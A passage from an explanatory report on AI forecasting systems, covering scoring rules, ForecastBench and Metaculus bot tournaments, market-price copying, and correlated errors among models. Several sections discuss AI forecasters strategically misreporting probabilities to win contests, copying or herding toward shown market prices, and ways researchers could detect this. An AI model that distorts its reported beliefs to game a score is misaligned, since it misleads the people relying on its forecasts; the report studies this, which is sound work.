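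Practical limits on the reward can distort it too. Ye and colleagues cut off the log score at a probability of 0.1% so that one bad answer could not produce an enormous penalty. They prove that the cut-off rule is no longer proper for very unlikely events. A model that estimates an event's chance at 0.05% does better by reporting zero, because the penalty if the event happens is the same for both reports, and zero scores slightly higher if it doesn't.

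In all three papers, the reward is for accurate forecasts, not for beating an outside rival. Rewarding a model for finishing first against simulated rivals would train it directly on the incentives of a winner-take-all contest.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

A trained forecaster can improve by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into a better probability. Ye and colleagues separate the two. The information gap is the score the model is expected to lose because it found only part of the available evidence. The reporting gap is the score it is expected to lose because the probability it reports differs from the one supported by the evidence it found.

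For example, suppose the articles that a model finds support a probability of 70%. On half of such questions, all the available news would have supported 80%, and on the other half 60%. The model reports 60% every time. Under the Brier score:

Information gap = ½ × (0.8 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01

Reporting gap = (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01

Together they make up the whole expected loss of 0.02 relative to a forecaster who read everything and reported honestly.

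Ye and colleagues measured the two kinds of improvement by saving the articles that the original and the trained GLM-4.5-Air had found, then having several models forecast from each set without further searching. They used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The trained model's articles improved every model's forecasts, by 0.011 to 0.016. But the trained model beat the original by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any, so part of the improvement came from better default probabilities.

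Most of the measured gain therefore came from reporting, which is also where strategic misreporting would appear. But a model can have a reporting gap because it shades its forecasts toward its rivals' forecasts, because it is underconfident, or because it learned from a flawed training method. To detect strategy, a researcher would have to show that the gap changes with the contest while the evidence stays the same.

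Rewards can also change how much a model searches. Ye and colleagues trained a second copy of the same model with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that supplies the articles in advance. In the test, this copy used its search and other tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. A developer who trains a model only to report better probabilities may get one that does less research.

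### What the prompt tells the model

Bots that run on the same trained model can receive very different instructions. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots that they are professional forecasters "interviewing for a job". The prompt contains the question, the resolution criteria and a summary of the news. Metaculus asks each bot to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". It also advises the bot to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The bot must state a probability in the last line of its answer.

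The prompt does not mention rivals, prizes, rankings or the scoring rule, so it gives a model no direct reason to exaggerate in order to finish first. The mention of a job interview suggests an audience that judges ability, and concern for reputation can move a forecast toward the consensus or away from it. The line may also merely encourage careful work. The advice about the status quo probably affects the forecasts more directly, because it gives the model a direction in which to adjust them.

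Metaculus uses the same prompt for every language model it compares, so its bots' scores cannot be used to measure the effect of the interview line. The line may also influence other bots, since several outside developers say they started from Metaculus's template. Turtel and colleagues instead told the model that it was a forecasting analyst whose task was to produce a well-calibrated forecast, but they did not compare this framing with others either.

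A direct test would give one model the same question and articles under several prompts. The first could promise a reward for the best expected Brier score, the second could promise a prize for first place only, and the third could add to the second that the model is leading a rival who reports 50% on everything. If the model responds to contest incentives, it should report its belief under the first prompt and move toward 50% under the third. The researcher would need many answers per prompt, because a model's reports vary between attempts.

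### Whether copies of a model choose differently

In a crowded winner-take-all contest, the best strategy is to differ from most of the other entrants. Copies of one model may be bad at this. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this ability with the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose side A or B. Players on the less popular side win a point, and the others lose one. Each of the 11 players was a language model that saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own recent results. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and none knew which models the others used.

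Chong and colleagues compared the results with two predictions. In one, all the Pro players follow the same rule without considering that the others do too. In the other, they split between the two sides as well as the game allows. Each figure is the Pro players' average points per round minus the Flash-Lite players' average.

| Pro players out of 11 | Measured | Predicted if they follow one rule | Predicted if they spread out |
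|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The Pro players behaved as if they followed one rule. Their choices had a correlation of about 0.24 with one another, while the Flash-Lite players' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 players ran on Pro, the stronger model, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if they had tossed coins. Even coin tossers lose on average, because the losing side is always the larger one.

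Giving every player a private random number reduced the correlation at two of the three group sizes tested, but the Pro players did not regain an advantage. They could have used the number to choose differently from other copies, but their choices matched the simplest rule for doing so only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Six out of 11 players is a majority, so any rule that all six Pro players follow will put them on the losing side. Their large loss therefore does not prove that they tried to predict the other players' choices and got them wrong. The study is also small, with one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs for each combination. Chong and colleagues cite a similar result from a study by Ballestero and colleagues. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, copies of a model chose the same option 27% of the time,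 compared with 4% for people.

This is only indirect evidence about forecasting. The players chose between two arbitrary sides and had no belief about an outside event, so they had no honest report to distort. They also won by being in the minority, whereas a forecaster has to be both different and right. The theory of crowded contests requires forecasts to spread out, and the results make it less likely that copies of one model would do this without instructions. The results do not show how far a model would move a probability to beat its rivals.

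## What happens when AI forecasters can see a crowd forecast or market price

A forecaster who can see a good crowd forecast should normally use it. A market price or crowd median combines what many people know, so it is more accurate than most individual forecasts, and a bot that submits it unchanged will score respectably. But anyone who already has the crowd forecast learns nothing from that bot, and if every forecaster copied the crowd forecast, it would never improve.

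### Updating, herding and copying

Suppose a market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70%, and a language model that has not seen the price puts it at 55%. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine two such forecasts by giving a weight λ to the disagreement between them:

Combined forecast = price + λ × (model's forecast − price)

The best weight for the model's own forecast depends on its record on past questions. It is high if outcomes tended to fall on the model's side of the price, and zero if the model's disagreements with the price were unrelated to the market's errors. With a weight of 0.4, the best forecast is 64%. A model that saw the price and reported 64% would be updating sensibly, because the price is evidence. Reporting 68% would be herding, since that is closer to the price than the model's record justifies, and reporting 70% would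 be copying the price.

At the best weight, the model improves the market's Brier score by this amount:

Improvement = λ² × average squared disagreement

If the two forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, the improvement is 0.16 × 0.0225 = 0.0036. A forecast copied from the price never differs from it, so the improvement is zero.

A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast. Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight models, without search tools, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining all four models' forecasts with the existing ones gave a 3.4% improvement over the existing ones alone. Among the market and crowd questions, the models were most useful where few people had taken part.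 Their total weight in the combined forecast was 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on those with the most. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was about as large but not statistically significant.

When the models could see the existing forecast, the improvement they offered fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Moving a fixed fraction of the way toward the crowd would not have caused this drop, because giving the models' forecasts more weight could have undone it. The forecasts therefore probably lost some of the models' own information. Herding does the same harm, although nothing in the test gave the models a motive to follow the crowd.

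Stronger systems may have more to add to a market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests a system that researches each question. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the best combination of the two, which gave the system about a third of the weight, was more accurate than either alone. How much a forecaster gains from seeing a price also depends on what it can work out alone. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), current market data reduced the squared error of company earnings forecasts by 0.60% for a simple statistical model and by 0.14% for a richer one.

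The prompt can encourage models to update their forecasts. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studies markets on whether particular words will be mentioned, reports that models' forecasts are better calibrated when the models treat the market probability as a baseline to evaluate.

### How ForecastBench scores market questions

ForecastBench is the main test of AI forecasters that can see a price. Each round has 500 questions, half of them market questions from platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Rounds take place every two weeks, and entrants have 24 hours to submit, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

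The Forecasting Research Institute records the market price, or the crowd forecast if the platform is not a market, when it builds the question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models on the tournament leaderboard receive this price with the question. The tournament also allows search tools and additional training. A separate baseline leaderboard covers models that get neither the price nor any tools.

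Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On the tournament leaderboard, a market question counts as difficult if the market itself did badly on it:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the due date

A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. For publication, the institute adds back the market's average Brier score, C, and converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

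Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few readers have a feel for squared errors. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always predicts 50%, which earns an unadjusted Brier score of 0.25, gets 50. Their post at first called the index strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed out that taking a square root can destroy this property. The square root doesn't change how forecasters rank, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

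### How much the price is worth

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, calculates what an entrant would score by submitting the price it was shown, using the institute's public data as of August 11, 2026. On 3,175 resolved questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the newer price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767. Copying the shown price therefore gives an adjusted score of about 0.0076. With C at 0.0769 on that date, this converts to an index of 70.93.

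| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Institute's baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Exact copy of the shown price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Exact copy of the due-date price | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, the best AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

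The baseline figures come from an experiment in which the institute ran the same models on the same questions with and without the price. The models did barely better than always predicting 50% when they couldn't see the price. Even when they could, their forecasts were worse than the price itself, and about as accurate as the price would be with random errors of 13 percentage points added. They typically moved further from the price than their evidence justified, which is the opposite of herding.

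A plain model that stays near the price can therefore rank high. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of April 20, 2026, on which Gemini 3 Pro was third overall and GPT-5 fifth. Each gave a single response without search and could see the crowd forecast. Their market scores were 75.6 and 74.5. C was lower at that time, so copying the shown price would have scored about 74.8, assuming that the price's age reduced accuracy as much as in the August data.

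Dominus also tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat or lose to the market by chance, so Dominus used a correction that aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. After this correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses the due-date price, which is ten days newer and more accurate, so an entry could improve on the price it was shown and still be counted among the 442. The 527 entries also probably include runs that never received a price, since the tournament leaderboard listed only 273. Comparing published index scores with the 70.93 line avoids both problems, and 204 of the 273 entries scored at or below that line.

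Two forecasters beat the market by a statistically significant margin without correction for multiple comparisons: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that they need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data.

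The institute's posts confirm the age of the price, the market-based adjustment and the index formula. Dominus's figure of 80.3 for the superforecasters' April score matches the reproduced leaderboard. The 70.93 line and the count of 442 are Dominus's own calculations, made with published code.

A preprint from Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, reaches a similar conclusion by another method. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much a statistical model's predictions improve when it has an AI forecast as well as the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, adding the AI forecast raised the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer AI models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from a single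 round. Systems with research tools, submitted by outside teams, seemed to add somewhat more than plain AI models. That would fit the results of *AIA Forecaster*, though the preprint calls the signal fragile.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had reached parity with superforecasters because it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from them. The leading system, Cassi, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. When the institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters', the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Equally accurate forecasters would often differ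 by this much, but the tests cannot prove that the accuracy is equal.

The institute added that its results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them, and that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment replied eight days later that the superforecasters' July 2024 forecasts were a snapshot, not a live competitor. The superforecasters normally work in teams, but here they had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the average at around eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in its client work. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* also quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters were not tested on any of the same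 questions.

On 57 market questions, the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173 Brier points, and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 on later ones. Cassi's lead of about 0.005 shows greater skill only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions raised their margin only to 0.0179. That correction does not account for any change in the markets' accuracy since 2024.

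Changes in the index can also be misleading. None of the superforecasters' forecasts changed between April and August, but their market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because C rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. Good Judgment's April comparison, 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system, was correct when published, but comparing those scores with August's would understate how much the best AI system had improved.

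Good Judgment's most pointed objection is that nobody has investigated whether the leading systems copy the market prices in their prompts. It cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. They called this a shortcut and used it to explain why GPT-4.5 had outranked newer models on market questions.

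But GPT-4.5 is an older model that the institute ran with a simple prompt, so its behaviour is weak evidence about Cassi's. Copying also cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6, since exactly copying the market price would have scored about 71 with the shown price or 72 with the live one. Cassi may well start from the market price, as the name of an earlier entry, ensemble_2_crowdadj, suggests an adjustment based on the crowd forecast. If it does, its higher score comes from either improving on that price or luck.

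The superforecasters were also given the market price, which accompanied all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Access to a price was therefore not an advantage unique to the AI systems, and the superforecasters used it well enough to forecast more accurately than the market price did.

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system did as well as the market but no better, and according to the system's explanation for one decision, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market in September 2025, when they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. On a single decision, however, the difference between 92% and 100% is only 0.006 Brier points. Rate decisions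 also attract heavy trading, so their market prices may be among the hardest to beat.

Good Judgment's July reply also cited the large margins by which Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots, but Wilson has since found almost no gap between them. Copying cannot explain that result, so it is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's market scores, although Metaculus's professionals are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters.

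### Why a resemblance to the price does not prove copying

Two well-informed forecasters will usually agree, especially on easy questions. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. This produces a high correlation between forecasts and prices even if the forecaster often disagrees with the market on the other questions.

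Suppose the prices across a set of questions have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and a forecaster differs from them by independent errors with a standard deviation of e points:

Correlation with the price = 35 ÷ √(35² + e²)

Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had a correlation above 0.99. By itself, a correlation this high doesn't rule out forecasts that usually differ from the market price by a few points. Differences of 10 points give a correlation of 0.96, and differences of 4 points give 0.994.

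Exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than correlation is, and the evidence against GPT-4.5 includes both. Near matches are harder to interpret. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. It may have copied the price it was shown, looked up a live price, or independently given 1% to many events that the market also priced at 1%. Outside entrants do not publish their prompts, so we can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is correct.

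A forecast that copies the price may still be honest. If a model has no useful information of its own, the price is its best estimate, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting that price. An experimenter could distinguish copying from sensible updating by showing the same model different prices for the same question while keeping all other evidence fixed. A copying model's forecast would move as far as the price did, while a sensibly updating model's forecast would move less, depending on how reliable such prices had been.

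### Hiding the crowd forecast

An organiser can prevent entrants from copying a forecast by hiding it. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions and can give this hidden period extra weight. If the period counts for half of a question's score, a forecaster who waits to see the crowd forecast loses at least half of the points that the same forecast could otherwise earn, and if it counts for the whole score, that forecaster earns no points.

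Metaculus withheld its professionals' forecasts from the bots for the same reason. Foresight Arena, the contest for AI agents, prevents entrants from copying one another by keeping their forecasts hidden until after the deadline. Before the deadline, each agent submits a cryptographic code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. Afterwards, it reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code, so the agent cannot change its forecasts later.

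None of these measures hides outside markets. A bot with a search tool may find a Polymarket price for the same event, or a news article that quotes one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore includes runs that block prediction-market sites. It also uses questions written by AI agents, although a search found that 21 of them matched events with market contracts.

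Hiding the price usually makes individual forecasts less accurate, as the drop from 68.1 to 51.5 on ForecastBench shows. But the organiser can combine the forecasts with the price afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that this works better than showing models the price first, because their models' forecasts added about twice as much to the crowd forecast when the models hadn't seen it.

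### Scoring the edge over the market

Foresight Arena leaves the market price visible and scores agents on how much they improve on it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define the Alpha Score as the difference between two Brier scores:

Alpha Score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

The market price is the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers on Polymarket at the deadline. If the price is 60% and an agent reports 80%, the agent earns 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it does not. An agent that reports exactly the market price earns zero either way.

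Let b be the market price, r the agent's report and p the true probability:

Expected Alpha Score = (b − p)² − (r − p)²

Standard deviation = 2 × |r − b| × √(p(1 − p))

The rule is proper for the same reason the peer score is. The score's standard deviation is proportional to the distance between the report and the price. A report far from the price therefore reveals more about an agent's skill, but luck also affects its score more.

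It takes many resolved questions to tell whether an agent forecasts better than the market price. For an agent that typically differs from the price by 15 points, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02. Detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about 1,400. Their leaderboard figures come from a simulation, so they do not show whether any real agent beats the market.

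An Alpha Score makes copying visible but does not lower the copier's rank. The formula uses the same market score for everyone who answers the same questions, so ranking them by Alpha Score gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The Vaticinus preprint confirms this on all 25 of its ForecastBench rounds. ForecastBench's adjusted market score is an Alpha Score with the sign reversed, and a copier would still have finished above most of the August entrants. Dominus recommends drawing the copier's score as a line on the leaderboard so that readers can see which entrants did better than copying.

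### What a score of zero is worth

Whether an entrant should settle for zero depends on its goal. Suppose a contest has 100 independent questions, the market price is 60% on each, and an entrant correctly believes the chance is 70%. The table shows the results of reporting the same probability on every question.

| Report | Expected total Alpha | Chance of a total below zero | Chance of a total of 3 or more |
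|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (exact copy) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 61% | 0.19 | 2% | 0% |
| 65% | 0.75 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% (honest) | 1.00 | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 0 | 45% | 5% |

A developer whose clients would be embarrassed if its system lost to the market has good reason to copy the market price or herd toward it. Honest reports have the highest expected total but a 12% chance of a total below zero. Reporting 61% reduces that risk to 2%, and copying the market removes it. Copying is even more attractive to a developer who doubts its system. If the market is right that the true chance is 60%, honestly reporting a mistaken belief of 70% gives an expected total of −1, while copying still scores zero.

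The developer could also advertise that a system reporting 61% had beaten the market, and that claim would be true 98% of the time. But the system's forecasts would give readers less than a fifth of the improvement that honest forecasts would. Publishing how much each entrant beat or trailed the market by, as well as whether it won, would expose this.

Copying the crowd forecast scores zero, which is little use to an entrant who must come first in a strong or crowded field. If winning takes a total score of 3, copying cannot win and honest forecasts win only 2% of the time. Exaggerating forecasts to 80% raises the chance of winning to 5% but eliminates the entrant's expected edge.

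In a weak field, the same entrant should stay close to the market. Copying the market exactly scores zero, which wins if every rival finishes below zero. If the best rivals are copiers, who also score zero, reporting 61% beats them 98% of the time, compared with 84% for reporting honestly.

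## Why AI forecasters make the same errors

Bots that have never seen a rival's forecast or a market price can still give nearly the same forecasts and make the same errors. Their models learn from much the same text, developers train those models in similar ways, and many bots read the same news. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out in an average, so the average of ten such bots' forecasts may be little more accurate than one bot's forecast.

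### Three models, 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model worked alone, received only the question and its background, and had to reply with a single number. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

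These models are well behind the ones that leading bots now use. Their training data may also have included some of the answers, because Spiro ran them in 2025 on questions that had resolved since 2019. On 154 questions, 27% of the total, all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%, and Spiro treated those answers as probably leaked. Excluding those questions barely changed the mean correlation, which rose to 0.78. But this filter misses questions whose answers leaked to only one or two of the models, and it removes only questions on which all three were right.

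The definition of error matters more. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each miss that figure by about 27 percentage points, at random and independently. Both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it does not, so their errors measured against the outcomes have a correlation of 0.77, even though their mistakes about the probabilities are unrelated. Some of the correlation that Spiro found must come from chance in the outcomes.

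The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same questions give a rough idea of how much of the models' shared error was unavoidable. The crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If nobody could have done better than the crowd, about two thirds of the shared error was unavoidable, and the models' avoidable errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. This is still high, but it is a more cautious estimate of how far the models think alike than the correlation of 0.77 for all their errors. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, which is fair only if the human studies measured errors in the same way.

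### How many independent forecasters they are worth

Correlation determines how much an average gains from extra members. If N forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent forecasters:

Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. For Spiro's three models, it gives 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Averaging the models' forecasts reduces the error variance by 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters.

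| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of models cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Spiro gives an effective number of about 1.3 for the three models, but that figure is the limit for an infinite number of models, not the value for three. A low effective number does not prove that the extra models are redundant, because the formula also counts chance in the outcome as shared error, and averaging more forecasts cannot remove it.

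*Shared Item-Level Error* cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, so newer models' errors are not necessarily more independent.

### Shared training and shared evidence

One source of the correlation is preference training, a late stage of a model's development. Trainers show the model pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjust it to make the better answer more likely. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared published versions of the same models from before and after this stage. They gave copies of each model general-knowledge questions with one right and one wrong answer, and measured how often the copies made the same mistakes.

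| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Tulu figures are better evidence than the Llama figures, because the Llama model was barely more accurate than guessing before preference training. Copies that are guessing will make different mistakes.

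The comparison isolates the effect of preference training well, but only between copies of one model. Copies of a model often disagree when the model wavers between two answers. Preference training evidently makes a model give the same answer more consistently, so its copies disagree less. The comparison does not show whether preference training also makes models from different companies more alike, which would help to explain Spiro's result. Begin and colleagues tested four small models from different developers, running each agent separately, and found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. But they did not repeat this test on versions from before preference training.

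The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and this probably increased the number of shared mistakes. But the answers were settled facts, so chance could not inflate the correlation as it does with forecasts.

Begin and colleagues also built a simulated prediction market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 traded in turn, each starting with $100 and seeing the current price. The traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten traders were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy (70.2%). With 5 to 40 traders, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. The errors of copies of the same model run separately had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing a price.

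When Begin and colleagues instructed each trader to take a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

AI forecasters also share evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports on groups of AI agents that discussed a question before forecasting it, with each agent given its own selection of documents. The groups did about equally well when agents shared 30%, 50% or 70% of the evidence, but clearly worse when they shared all of it. If every agent has read everything, discussion cannot bring up anything new. The result suggests that even a modest amount of private reading can make a group useful.

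Tournament bots often start from the same information. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots from the fall 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments. The organiser's template comes with one news service, AskNews, and a method for combining several forecasts. Most of the builders had customised the template, and several had added sources they hoped rivals would not have. The builder of one of the best bots said a bot does far better than the market when its research is exceptionally good. In one case, a question depended on a web page whose author had changed jobs, and that bot inferred from the job change that nobody was still updating the page.

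### When a different forecaster is worth more than a better one

An exact identity shows what an average gains from disagreement among its members:

Squared error of the average = members' average squared error − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast is 75%, and each model is 15 points from it, so the disagreement is 0.0225. Subtracting the disagreement from the average error leaves 0.0625, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

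A developer can use this to choose a second model whose forecasts will be averaged with those of a model that has a Brier score of 0.150. If the second model has the same score and its forecasts typically differ from the first model's by 4 percentage points, averaging would lower the score only to 0.1496. A less accurate model, with a score of 0.160, would lower it to about 0.141 if its forecasts typically differed by 24 points.

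Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, found a case of this in its own tests. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from the spring 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. The forecasts came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Mantic had trained to forecast. The researchers then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. They used a version of the log score that gives 0 for always reporting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

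The best team had two forecasts from Mantic's own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. For each model, the table shows how much lower the best team without it scored.

| Model left out | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Mantic's trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other general-purpose models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues supplied every model with research gathered in advance, so the differences probably come from the models more than from what they read.

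The study is small, and the losses have no confidence intervals. Choosing the best of 101 teams on the same questions used to score them also overstates how good the winner is. Aitchison and colleagues consider the ranking reliable and the sizes of the losses only indicative, but with 113 questions, luck could have affected the ranking too. At least one outside developer has acted on the same idea. Metaculus reports that nostreambot, which came 11th in spring 2026 and was the best bot with public code, includes Grok because it has a low correlation with the other models.

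In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) looked for the same pattern among 15 models and 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the plain average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions scored 0.241. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no correlation with weight (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

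This is weaker support than it looks. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the regression. Much of the regression's gain over the plain average may come from pulling overconfident forecasts toward 50%, and it beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

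Douven's data show more clearly that leaked answers may have affected the results, a concern that also applies to Spiro's older questions. On Douven's original 208 questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the large commercial models. On the 94 later questions, the difference was 9%.

Douven also warns against reading the identity as advice to seek disagreement for its own sake. Disagreement and the members' average error do not change independently. Adding random noise to every forecast increases both, but it increases the average error more.

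### Why bigger teams of bots did worse

FutureEval's results show the effect of both terms. In spring 2026, Metaculus formed teams of different sizes, adding bots in rank order, and compared each team with the professional forecasters. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten all scored around −2, and the differences between them were too small to rank. The score fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. Wilson reports that the pattern repeated in summer, when teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

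Correlated errors can explain why the gains stopped so early, but they can't explain the fall. In the formula for the effective number, adding an equally accurate forecaster never makes a team worse. So the lower-ranked bots must have been less accurate, and their disagreement with the others wasn't enough to make up for it. The identity applies only approximately here, because Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions and scores teams with a logarithmic rule.

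Using the median carries a further risk in a very large team, because a big group of similar forecasts can determine it. Metaculus ran more than a third of the 173 spring bots, mostly with the same prompt. Developers who want a reliable forecast would do better to combine a few strong bots that use different models and sources than to include every bot.

### Information cascades

Forecasters who hear each other's forecasts can make the same errors even when they all report honestly and try only to be accurate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each forecaster privately gets a clue that is right 70% of the time. They announce "yes" or "no" one after another, and each hears the earlier announcements.

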